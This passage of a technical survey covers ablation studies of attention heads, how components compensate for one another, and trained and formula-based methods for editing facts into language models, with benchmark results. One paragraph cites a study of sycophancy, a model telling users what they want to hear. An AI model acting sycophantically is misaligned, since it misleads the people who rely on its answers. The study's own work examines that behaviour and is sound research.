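Regression helps, but it can't solve the problem. Suppose the output is 2 if at least one of two heads, A and B, is kept, and 0 otherwise. No pair of scores can correctly predict both the effect of removing one head and the effect of removing two. If each run disables each head independently with probability p, the average output is 2 when A is kept and 2(1 − p) when A is disabled, because the output then depends on B. The fitted score for each head is the difference, 2p. At p = 5%, each score is 0.1, so the predicted drop from removing both heads is 0.2, a tenth of the true drop. At p = 50%, each score is 1, so the prediction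 for removing both is correct, but the predicted drop from removing one is 1 when the true drop is 0.

A good correlation on random masks is weak evidence against this failure. When 5% of components are missing, any given pair is missing together in only one run out of 400, so mistakes about that pair barely affect the correlation. These mistakes matter much more in editing, because someone trying to erase a behaviour would overlook both heads, and someone pruning useless parts might remove both.

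Such pairs exist in real language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A few "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all of them shrank the gap between the two names' scores by only 5%, because eight other heads compensated.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the error from adding up single-component effects here. The gap was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing the three name movers reduced it by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so the sum misses nearly half of the damage. They also prove that, in the intact network, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when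 removed alone as a useless component, so no score computed from those three measurements can distinguish the two.

One response is to fit the scores to the results of removing many heads at once. In the two-head example, this gives both heads a score above zero. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted COAR to ten models that answer questions about images. They repeatedly blocked the flow of image information through groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results. The linear model explained more than 77% of the variation in the output, whereas removing single heads had revealed little. In 80% of cases for one model, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change.

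Kim and colleagues still found redundancy. They needed far more heads to destroy an answer than to produce it, and the gap widened as the models grew. If that trend continues, leave-one-out scores will become less informative for larger models.

### The price of pairwise terms

The direct repair is to add a term for each pair of components. For heads A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

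In the two-head example this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, and adding it to the sum makes the prediction exact. But N components form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 523,776 for a model with 1,024 heads and about 258 million for ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as unknowns. COAR used about 4.4 runs per unknown on ResNet-50. At that rate, fitting a term for every pair would take more than a billion runs per image and would still leave out groups of three or more.

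Finding the interactions takes far fewer runs if only a few of them matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits gradient-boosted trees to the measured masks and then extracts the largest interactions from the trees. Its largest budget is 8·N·log₂N runs, or about 82,000 for 1,024 heads. This budget is a rule of thumb from signal processing, without a guarantee for neural networks. The trees work best when large interactions contain smaller ones, for example when three parts that matter jointly also matter in pairs. Butler and colleagues found this pattern among words and image patches in a model's input, and they warn that the method works less well where it is absent.

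They also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, using history questions from the MMLU exam. The heads it selected gave higher test accuracy than those selected by a purely additive fit, and also beat the best of 5,000 random masks. The four pruning papers in the previous section lacked a similar check. This is good evidence that interactions are worth modelling, though it covers only one model and one subject.

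An editor who already knows which components will be removed doesn't need to fit pairwise interactions. Gong and colleagues first remove the three name movers, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining head has grown. This captures every interaction between that head and the removed set, including higher-order ones, and the number of tests grows linearly with the number of heads. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The figure was about 40% when the ranking was made after removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so a ranking made for one edit can't be reused for another.

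### When the sum predicts too much damage

Adding up scores can also overestimate the effect of an edit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), lists pairs of heads that changed the output less when removed together than the sum of their single effects. For one pair, the joint effect was 0.004 and the sum was 0.019. At least one of these heads must have an effect of 0.0095 or more when removed alone, so removing the other as well reverses part of the change. Two heads that push in opposite directions would produce this result. The study describes such heads as interchangeable backups, but removing two backups should change the output by more than the sum.

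Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind also explains much of what looks like backup behaviour. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its reverse (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later components then contributed to the verdict. The contributions mostly followed a straight line:

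contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 components and negative for 52 of those. A component with a negative slope counteracts the main signal in the intact model and stops doing so when the signal is removed. This looks like a backup switching on, although the way the component responds to the signal has not changed.

Moving λ from 1 to 0 changes the later component's contribution by −γ, which acts as a fixed pairwise term. Adding up single-component scores still gives the wrong total, but the error follows a rule, which is encouraging for prediction. The size of γ rose with the alignment between the main neuron's output weights and the later component's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, alignment doesn't indicate whether the later component opposes or reinforces the signal, so it can't replace the experiment yet.

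### Reading effects from the weights

If alignment between weights carries some information about effects, it may be possible to predict an edit's effect by inspecting the weights, without masks or regression. The simplest method, treating large weights as important, often fails, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows why.

Turner and colleagues took a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and multiplied out the matrices between its parts. This gives about 331 million "virtual weights", one for every direct connection, such as the one from the current token to the score of a possible next token. The largest such weight from the token "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection affects the output about a thousandth as much as the strongest connections from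 "IN". They call such connections interference weights, and attribute them to the model passing many connections through a channel only 256 numbers wide, which makes some large weights by-products of others.

They therefore ranked the virtual weights by their estimated effect on the output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a 1% rise in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Ranking the weights by size instead gave far worse results at every fraction removed.

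This test is also relevant to whether scores can be added, since the ranking scores each connection separately and the test removes some 230 million together. If many of the weak connections had been backups for one another, the loss should have risen much more. But the ranking depends on running the model on text, so it can't be computed from the weights alone. Users also can't apply the ranking directly as an edit, because each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, and no change to the original parameters removes just one.

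In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) interprets a model without training a second one to explain it, starting from an exact sum. Each component adds its activation times a fixed list of output weights to the model's running total, so its share of any token's final score is a simple product, and the shares add up to the components' total contribution. But these shares describe a single run of the intact model, and deleting a component changes the inputs to later ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that a component's direct contribution and the effect of deleting it agree much less than one would expect, because later layers compensate for deleted ones.

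Oskin therefore checks his readings by deleting components. In a model he trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction. Removing 13 of them changed the prediction, while removing 13 random components didn't. The model still produced the same token when he kept just eight components and zeroed every other one at that position. Keeping eight random components never produced that token in 115 attempts.

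He then names components by the tokens whose predictions they drive. This method can name nearly half the components in each model, and a component's name helps predict how much worse the model performs without it. The names again come from observing the model as it runs. A component's output weights alone narrow down the tokens it promotes to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or roughly 7,000 tokens in GPT-2, which is too broad to predict the effect of an edit.

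The weights were more useful for making edits than for predicting their effects. Oskin added an association that the model lacked by setting the input and output weights of one spare unit, both calculated from the model's existing weights. The desired token rose from 578th place to first, and the loss on other text increased by 0.25%. A rank-one update, a standard way to edit facts by adding the product of one column and one row to a weight matrix, increased that loss about 40 times as much just to bring the token into the top ten.

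## How does a network learn to write a fact into a language model?

Oskin calculated his new association from the model's existing weights. A trained editor learns such a calculation from thousands of sample corrections.

In an early approach, Anton Sinitsin and colleagues trained the target network so that a few ordinary gradient steps would correct one answer without disturbing the rest. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) credits them with introducing the problem in 2020. Their method changes the target before any edit is requested, and Mitchell and colleagues found that it needed too much memory for models with billions of weights. Later editors train a separate network to make the edits and leave the target unchanged until an edit is requested.

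### KnowledgeEditor rescales the gradient

KnowledgeEditor, which De Cao and colleagues published in 2021, starts from the gradient of the loss for the new answer. Fine-tuning would follow this gradient directly. KnowledgeEditor instead takes the question, the old answer and the new answer as text, compresses them into one vector with a small recurrent network, and uses the vector to compute a change for each weight matrix:

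ΔW = g · (A ⊙ G + B)

G is the gradient for the matrix W, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. A rescales the gradient, B adds a correction, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch off the whole change. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, A and B would each have almost 17 million entries, so KnowledgeEditor builds each one by multiplying a column vector by a row vector, which takes only 8,192 numbers. A version that didn't use the gradient learned far too slowly.

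During training, the limit on how far other predictions may drift starts loose, and the training program tightens it by a fifth whenever more than 90% of the edits succeed. De Cao and colleagues tested the editor on BART-base, a question-answering model with 139 million weights:

| Method | New answer given | Also given to rephrasings | Other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 97.8% | 67.6% |
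| Fine-tuning, first layer only | 98.7% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7% | 86.5% | 98.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rephrasings | 94.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| KnowledgeEditor, with a limit on the size of the weight change instead | 99.1% | 97.2% | 46.7% |

The last row confirms that a small weight change can do a lot of damage. Fine-tuning one layer performed respectably, but it changed 8.6% of the other answers, compared with 1.3% for KnowledgeEditor. On a fact-checking task, one-layer fine-tuning kept 99.4% of the other verdicts, but the edit carried over to only 42.2% of rephrasings, compared with 95.3% for KnowledgeEditor when its training included rephrasings.

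These results didn't hold for larger models. When Mitchell and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor for two of them, its edits succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-J, which has six billion weights, and 4% of the time on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion. Mitchell and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but Yao and colleagues also measured low reliability for KnowledgeEditor on GPT-J.

### MEND transforms two vectors instead of a matrix

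Mitchell and colleagues' editor, MEND, transforms the whole gradient rather than rescaling it. The size of the gradient makes this difficult, because a general linear map from one 4096 × 4096 matrix to another needs 4096⁴ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) parameters, roughly 47,000 times as many as GPT-J has.

However, the gradient contains much less information than its size suggests. For a single token, a layer multiplies its input u by W to get z = Wu. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss L changes with zᵢ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only zᵢ, and raising Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises zᵢ by uⱼ times that amount. By the chain rule,

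∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ

or, for the whole matrix, ∇L = δuᵀ. This is an outer product, a matrix formed by multiplying a column by a row, and a matrix of this form has rank one. All 16.8 million entries of the gradient follow from the 8,192 numbers in u and δ, which ordinary training code computes anyway.

MEND therefore turns u and δ into two new vectors, ũ and δ̃. Even a full linear map between lists of 8,192 numbers would need only 67 million parameters, and MEND gets by with fewer because it passes the numbers through a narrow bottleneck. With x standing for u and δ joined end to end, it computes

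h = x + relu(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁x + b) + o₁)

(ũ, δ̃) = h + relu(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂)

The U and V matrices are thin, which creates the bottleneck. The s and o vectors scale and shift the result separately for each layer of the target, while layers of the same shape share everything else. Both U matrices start at zero, so MEND at first returns its input unchanged, and training begins close to an ordinary gradient step. On distilGPT-2, a small language model, random starting weights cut the share of successful edits from 86% to 27%, and leaving out a step that brings u and δ to a common scale cut it to 2%.

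The edit adds up the contributions of all tokens t, with a learned step size α:

W̃ = W − α Σₜ δ̃ₜũₜᵀ

An edit that covers ten tokens can therefore have rank ten, whereas KnowledgeEditor has only a rank-one mask and a rank-one correction, however long the new text is. Mitchell and colleagues suspect this is one reason it fails on longer passages.

MEND trains with the loop described in the first section, which balances success on a rephrasing against changes to an unrelated answer. The constant c, which sets that balance, is 0.1. In GPT-style targets, only the six MLP matrices in the last three blocks can be edited. In each round, the training program runs the target on the question, stores u and δ for each token and each editable layer, and passes each pair through MEND to get the weight change. After updating MEND's weights and step sizes, it discards the edited target and starts the next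 round from the original. Keeping the target fixed saves memory, but MEND therefore never trains on gradients from an already edited model, which causes problems over long sequences of edits.

The new answers in the training data don't have to be true, because the editor has to learn how to change an answer. For example, the data might change Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa.

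Mitchell and colleagues compared the methods by edit success, the average accuracy on the edited input and its rephrasings:

| Target and task | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights), continuing a passage | 55% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-J (6 billion), continuing a passage | 80% | 1% | 88% |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion), answering questions | 58% | 3% | 88% |
| T5-XXL (11 billion), answering questions | 87% | 4% | 89% |

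MEND is the most successful in every row, but it beats fine-tuning by only two points on T5-XXL, and neither method measurably reduced that model's accuracy on other questions. The benefit is clearer on GPT-J, where fine-tuning raised perplexity on other text by 0.125 and MEND by 0.031. MEND also makes its change in one step, while fine-tuning may take up to 100.

An even simpler alternative is a cache that stores the target's internal state for each edited question and returns the new answer whenever a later question produces a similar state. On BART-base, the cache slightly beat MEND at answering questions, with over 99% edit success against 98%. It did worse on a harder version of the same task (32% against 66%) and failed completely at continuing passages. It also needs a carefully chosen similarity threshold, since doubling the threshold cut accuracy on other questions by 22 points.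 A trained editor is therefore hard to justify for short, simple questions, but it has an advantage when wording varies or answers are long.

### Why an edit spills over to other inputs

A two-number example shows where side effects come from. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and add the rank-one edit

(0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0)

This puts a 1 in the bottom-left corner of W. The output for the input (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a shift of (0, 1). The output for (0, 1) doesn't change. The output for (0.6, 0.8) moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4), a shift of (0, 0.6).

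In general, an edit δ̃ũᵀ shifts the output for input x by δ̃ multiplied by the dot product ũ · x. Here the dot products are 1, 0 and 0.6. Only inputs at right angles to ũ are completely unaffected, which limits how local the edit can be. But the edit also needs overlap to generalize, because a rephrasing gets the new answer only if its input overlaps with ũ.

Suppose (0.6, 0.8) comes from an unrelated question. An editor can keep its output unchanged by using ũ = (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). The dot product with (1, 0) is still 1, and the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. However, the output for (0, 1) now shifts by (0, −0.75). In two dimensions, no choice of ũ can leave both outputs unchanged and still edit the output for (1, 0). This is much easier in a layer with 4,096 inputs, where two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64. MEND's training loss rewards it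 for finding directions that change the outputs for the rephrasings but not for the unrelated questions.

MEND makes mistakes on similarly worded questions, whose inputs are far from random. Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model with 770 million weights to answer "Opel" when asked which car company makes the Astra. The edited model still answered Ford for the Mustang and Jeep for the Wrangler, but it wrongly answered "Opel" for the F-150 and the Golf. After an edit that made Michael Jackson the artist behind *Thriller*, the model also named him as the band that recorded *Back in Black*.

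Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to drawing the locality examples at random. A random question is rarely close to the edited one, so the loss seldom penalises changed answers to similar questions. They suggest training on harder examples.

### MALMEN fits many facts at once

To make several edits together, MEND computes a change for each one and adds them up. On BART-base, edit success fell from 98% for a single edit to 89% for 25 edits and 67% for 125. (Mitchell and colleagues' text gives 96% for 25 edits, but their table gives 89%.)

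The two-number layer shows how adding up edits can go wrong. Suppose fact A should shift the output for (1, 0) by (0, 1), and fact B should shift the output for (0.6, 0.8) by (0, −1). Two separate rank-one edits that each point along their own input are

(0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0) and (0, −1)ᵀ(0.6, 0.8)

Each edit works perfectly alone. Their sum has a bottom row of (0.4, −0.8), which shifts the second output number by only 0.4 for fact A and −0.4 for fact B, because each edit cancels 60% of the other's effect.

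Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, fixed this with an editor called MALMEN. It has the same network as MEND, but it treats each proposed change only as a statement of what should happen to one input. If the change Sⱼ belongs to input uⱼ, the desired shift is dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ. MALMEN collects the inputs as the columns of a matrix U and the shifts as the columns of D, then looks for one change S that fits them all:

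minimise ‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²

This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a learned number that sets the penalty on large changes. In the example, λ = 0 gives a bottom row of (1, −2), which produces both shifts exactly. It also shifts the output for (0, 1) by −2, so the exact fit reduces locality. With λ = 0.1, the row is (0.8, −1.6), which gives each fact 80% of its shift and reduces the shift for (0, 1) to −1.6.

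The penalty is also necessary because UUᵀ has no inverse when there are fewer edited tokens than input dimensions, so the formula fails without λ. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, training crashed on one model and produced an editor with 0% reliability on another.

Thousands of edits also require a lot of memory, because passing the error back from the edited target into the editor normally means storing every intermediate result in both networks. MALMEN splits this into two stages. It first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each edited weight matrix, which takes the same amount of storage for ten edits as for ten thousand. It then processes the editor's inputs in small batches. The editor's gradient is the same as it would be without the split.

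| Target | Edits at once | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million weights) | 512 | Sum | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| BERT-base | 512 | MALMEN | 93.0% | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 512 | Sum | 52.2% | 50.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-2 | 512 | MALMEN | 99.7% | 96.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 8,192 | MALMEN | 99.7% | 92.8% | 25.1% |

BERT-base judges whether claims are true, while the other two models answer questions. Tan and colleagues count an unrelated question as a success only if the edited model answers it correctly, so questions that GPT-J already got wrong before the edit also lower its locality score. The low figures therefore don't mean that MALMEN ruined three-quarters of GPT-J's answers. MALMEN's locality on the large models stayed within two points of the best method's at every number of edits.

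### What do formulas achieve without a trained editor?

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, needs no trained editor. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It treats an MLP matrix as a memory that maps an input k to an output v. For a fact about the Eiffel Tower, k is the layer's input at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". ROME uses 20 steps of gradient descent to find an output v that makes the new answer likely, then calculates the edit:

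W̃ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x on a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying W̃ by k gives exactly v, and of all the changes that achieve this, ROME's alters the outputs on the sampled text least on average. If most of the inputs in the two-number example were close to (0.6, 0.8), the formula would turn the edit's direction from (1, 0) towards (1, −0.75). ROME thus uses text statistics to calculate the kind of direction that MEND has to learn.

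Its successor MEMIT handles many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. Like MALMEN, it solves a least-squares problem, but it finds the desired shifts by running a separate optimisation for each fact, while MALMEN finds them with a trained network that transforms a gradient in one pass.

Once trained, the editors are much faster. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME took 12.3 hours, or about four seconds per edit. If training MEND takes a full day, it becomes faster overall only after roughly 19,600 edits, far more than it can apply accurately at once. ROME would finish a few dozen edits within minutes, long before MEND was trained.

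MALMEN is a better argument for training a network to make edits. Tan and colleagues report that training MALMEN and using it to insert 16,384 facts into GPT-J took 12.25 hours on one GPU, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. If MEMIT's time grows in proportion to the number of facts, MALMEN is faster for more than about 6,000 edits.

Training also requires data. Tan and colleagues used 244,173 training questions with rephrasings and trained a new editor for each target. ROME and MEMIT require a sample of ordinary text and the position of the subject in each sentence. Mazzia and colleagues list efficiency as a fourth property of a good edit, alongside reliability, generality and locality, and complain that researchers tend to ignore it.

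*Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of accuracy on more recent models. They made 8,000 edits to each of three models, using a set of ordinary questions (zsRE) and a set of deliberately false statements (CounterFact). Each cell gives reliability, generality and locality in per cent.

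| Target | Edits | MEMIT | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | zsRE | 86.2 / 67.2 / 26.0 | 98.8 / 88.5 / 24.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | zsRE | 59.6 / 54.1 / 27.0 | 90.1 / 82.9 / 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | zsRE | 62.2 / 55.4 / 26.2 | 93.0 / 85.3 / 45.9 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 95.5 / 36.5 / 11.6 | 62.4 / 22.3 / 39.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | CounterFact | 53.2 / 34.2 / 13.8 | 46.0 / 26.2 / 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CounterFact | 63.6 / 34.0 / 10.6 | 94.9 / 50.5 / 63.6 |

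On ordinary questions, the trained editor is clearly better at inserting facts into all three models. Its scores on GPT-J are close to those Tan and colleagues reported, which makes both sets of results more believable. On false statements, MEMIT inserts more facts into two of the three models but does more damage to unrelated facts. MEND's reliability is below 3% in all six tests.

Neither MALMEN nor MEMIT had consistently smaller side effects on other tasks. After 8,000 zsRE edits, Llama-2-7B's accuracy at recognising sentences with the same meaning fell from 81.5% to 34.7% with MALMEN but barely changed with MEMIT. Its accuracy on commonsense questions fell three points with MALMEN and nearly thirteen with MEMIT. Gu and colleagues' MMLU scores are uninformative because even the unedited model scored below chance, at 13.9%.

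Gu and colleagues ran this comparison to promote HORSE, their own trained editor, and left out ROME and AlphaEdit, a newer method that works by formula. HORSE uses the same least-squares formula as MALMEN, but first removes from each layer's desired shifts the part that points the same way as the previous layer's, so that neighbouring layers don't duplicate changes. On Llama-2-7B, it raised locality on zsRE from MALMEN's 45.8% to 60.2%. Leaving out the removal step lowered locality by only 2.2 points, so most of the gain must come from other changes, such as HORSE's training loss.

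### Learning where to edit

In most of these methods, the designers choose which weights to change. That choice can affect the results as much as the choice of editor. When Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to edit GPT-J's attention matrices instead of its MLP matrices, edit success fell from 88% to 54%. MALMEN edits the second matrix of each MLP layer in the last six blocks. Switching to the first matrix reduced its reliability on BERT-base from 93.0% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing between true and false.

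There is no reliable rule for choosing which part of a model to edit. ROME's designers chose their layers by causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and checks which internal states restore the right answer. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that causal tracing poorly predicts which layer is best to edit. KnowledgeEditor could change any part of its target model. On BART-base, it concentrated its changes on the attention weights that determine which tokens draw on which others, though the gradient was largest elsewhere.

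In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an editor network to choose which weights to change. A vision transformer classifies an image by cutting it into patches and processing them much as a language model processes tokens. The editor takes the target's internal summary of a misclassified image and outputs a mask that selects rows and columns of six MLP matrices. Ordinary gradient descent then changes only the selected weights.

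Yang and colleagues first manually narrowed the search for where to edit the target model. They fine-tuned each group of three consecutive blocks on 100 photographs of volleyballs that it had labelled as basketballs. Fine-tuning the MLP layers in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generality and locality.

Collecting thousands of real mistakes for training would be expensive, so they make artificial ones. The training program pastes a small patch of one photograph onto another, which disturbs the target's prediction. It then updates the selected weights for a few steps to bring the prediction back to what it was without the patch. The editor's loss is

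(remaining difference between the predictions) + λ · (size of the mask)

The loss penalizes the size of the mask instead of including unrelated images, on the theory that changing fewer weights disturbs fewer predictions.

A mask of ones and zeros also makes training difficult, because the hard cutoff that produces it has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. During training, the editor therefore uses a steep but smooth curve between 0 and 1 instead. After training, it uses the hard cutoff, which users can adjust. A higher cutoff changes fewer weights, which improves locality but reduces generality.

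The test set contained 2,354 photographs and 1,952 AI-generated images, grouped by type of mistake. To make the locality test demanding, Yang and colleagues used 2,071 images that were hard for the target to classify. Nearly every method could correct a single image, but most sacrificed either generality or locality. The mask editor achieved the best combinations of the two, ahead of fine-tuning, ROME, KnowledgeEditor and MEND. ROME's poor results are understandable, since its designers built it for language models that process text from left to right.

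Yang and colleagues also replaced the learned masks with random masks of the same size. When the masks covered more than about 1.65% of the target's weights, the random ones worked roughly as well as penalising large changes during fine-tuning. Below that, they worked much worse than the learned masks. The learned masks overlapped strongly for images with the same type of mistake and much less for images with different types, so the editor tailors its choice of weights to the error. Averaging the masks from two or three images with the same type of mistake improved the edits further.

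Yang and colleagues tested one correction at a time on two sizes of vision transformer. They can't yet explain why training on pasted patches prepares the editor for real mistakes.

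## What happens when edits accumulate or a new fact has consequences?

Language models need repeated correction, so most edits are made to a model that earlier edits have already changed. Trained editors perform poorly under these conditions. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.7% reliability when MALMEN inserted 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in one batch. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 9.9% reliability when MALMEN inserted 8,000 similar facts into the same model in 400 batches of 20.

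### Why an editor drifts

MEND and MALMEN learn from gradients taken on one set of weights, and every edit moves the target away from those weights. A tiny network shows why this matters. Suppose it multiplies its input by w and then by a, so it outputs aw for an input of 1. The editor can change only w. If the output should be y, the error is e = aw − y, and the gradient of half the squared error with respect to w is ae. The editor subtracts α times this gradient, which leaves an error of

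(1 − αa²)e

If a is 1 during training, the editor learns α = 1, which removes the error completely. If edits to another layer then raise a to 1.2, the same editor overshoots and leaves an error of −0.44e. At a = 1.5 it leaves −1.25e, so the edit makes the error larger. A real editor has millions of parameters instead of one step size, but they too are tuned to weights that the target no longer has.

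Li and colleagues estimate that trained editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. They also tested longer sequences, in batches of 100. When MEND edited Llama-3-8B's judgments of whether claims were true, its reliability was 37.8% after 2,000 edits, 27.2% after 10,000 and 11.1% after 20,000. A model that always answered "true" would score about 50%. On the ordinary questions in zsRE, MEND's reliability was zero after 2,000 edits.

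Periodically retraining the editor on the edited target is the obvious remedy, but it helped little when Li and colleagues tried it after every three batches of 20 facts. MALMEN's reliability rose from 9.9% to 12.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 46.6% to 57.0% on Gemma-2-9B, another open model. The retraining may have been too short, since their average timings imply about seven minutes per round. Another likely cause is accumulated damage. Each edit may disturb the model only slightly, but an editor that trains on one edit at a time never encounters the combined effect of many.

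### RLEdit trains on whole sequences

Li and colleagues' own editor, RLEdit, can use the same network as MEND or MALMEN, but it trains on long sequences of edits. They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The editor is the agent and the target model is its environment:

- The state is the target's current weights together with the new fact. The editor receives both in condensed form, as the gradient for that fact on those weights.
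- The action is a weight change, Δ.
- The reward is high if the edited target gives the new answer and little else has changed.

For edit number t, the reward is

r = −(L_base + L_back + η‖Δ‖²)

L_base is much like MEND's loss. Its part for unrelated answers compares the target with the original, unedited model, so it also penalises damage left over from earlier edits. L_back applies the same loss to the previous ten facts, with a weight that shrinks by 5% for each step back, so a fact from ten edits ago still has about 60% of the full weight. The last term discourages large changes. Training runs through the whole sequence without resetting the target and adds up the rewards before adjusting the editor.

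Most reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the reward is differentiable, so the training program can compute directly how to improve the editor, as it does for MEND. The important change is that the editor is now trained on networks it has already edited. Without the reinforcement-learning framework, reliability on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 zsRE edits fell from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing L_back left reliability unchanged and lowered generality by 2.7 points, and removing the penalty on large changes made even less difference.

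### AlphaEdit on the same sequences

A trained editor also has to outperform AlphaEdit, which needs no training. AlphaEdit calculates a weight change with a formula, then removes the part that would affect existing knowledge by projecting the change onto that knowledge's null space. The null space consists of the directions at right angles to the inputs that retrieve the knowledge. In the two-number layer from the previous section, protecting the output for (0.6, 0.8) changes the edit's direction from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.64 times the (1, −0.75) used there.

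Li and colleagues ran both methods and MEMIT on the same sequences of zsRE questions. Each cell shows reliability, generality and locality, in per cent, on Llama-3-8B.

| Edits, in batches of 100 | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 57.7 / 52.5 / 25.8 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 32.6 | 88.7 / 83.9 / 47.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 31.7 | 93.8 / 88.7 / 31.7 | 85.5 / 80.7 / 43.4 |
| 10,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 89.6 / 86.8 / 31.0 | 86.5 / 83.1 / 42.0 |
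| 15,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 84.4 / 78.3 / 28.5 | 87.8 / 85.1 / 41.0 |
| 20,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 77.7 / 70.0 / 28.0 | 91.4 / 89.9 / 42.0 |

AlphaEdit inserts facts more successfully than RLEdit up to 10,000 edits, and RLEdit is more successful beyond that. On the false statements of CounterFact, AlphaEdit scores 94.2% on generality against RLEdit's 62.4% after 2,000 edits, and 75.3% against 62.3% after 10,000. Someone who plans to make a few thousand edits in large batches therefore has little reason to train an editor for the sake of reliability.

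Speed is a better reason. On 8,000 zsRE facts edited in batches of 20, RLEdit took 0.22 seconds per fact, including training time, and AlphaEdit took 6.2 seconds, for totals of about half an hour and nearly 14 hours. But RLEdit needs thousands of training facts, and CounterFact was too small to provide them and still leave more than 10,000 facts for testing.

Batch size matters too. AlphaEdit reached 86.8% reliability on Llama-3-8B with those 8,000 facts in 400 batches. When Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, inserted 8,000 zsRE facts into the same model one at a time, AlphaEdit's reliability was only 16.2%, compared with 81.4% for RLEdit. Making many separate updates seems to do more harm than adding many facts, so users who can wait would probably do better to save up corrections and apply them together.

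### HiEdit chooses the layers for each fact

RLEdit changes the same layers for every fact. HiEdit, the editor from Wang and colleagues, adds a second network that chooses among them. For Llama-3-8B on zsRE, there are 12 weight matrices to choose from. The selector receives the gradient for each matrix, as the two vectors that MEND also uses, and scores all 12. The editor then changes only the six with the highest scores. The selector has its own reward:

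(reward from editing the chosen matrices) − (reward from editing all 12)

This reward is positive only if leaving some matrices unchanged gives a better result. As with the masks for vision transformers, a hard choice has no useful gradient, so during training the program sends the error back through the scores.

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.48% over RLEdit, but the gain varies widely by model and metric. After 8,000 single zsRE edits, reliability on Gemma-2-9B was 82.1%, compared with 69.1% for RLEdit, while on Llama-3-8B it was 82.1%, compared with 81.4%. Llama-3-8B gained more in locality, which rose from 42.7% to 48.4%, and in retention of the first facts in the sequence, which rose from 70.7% to 75.2%.

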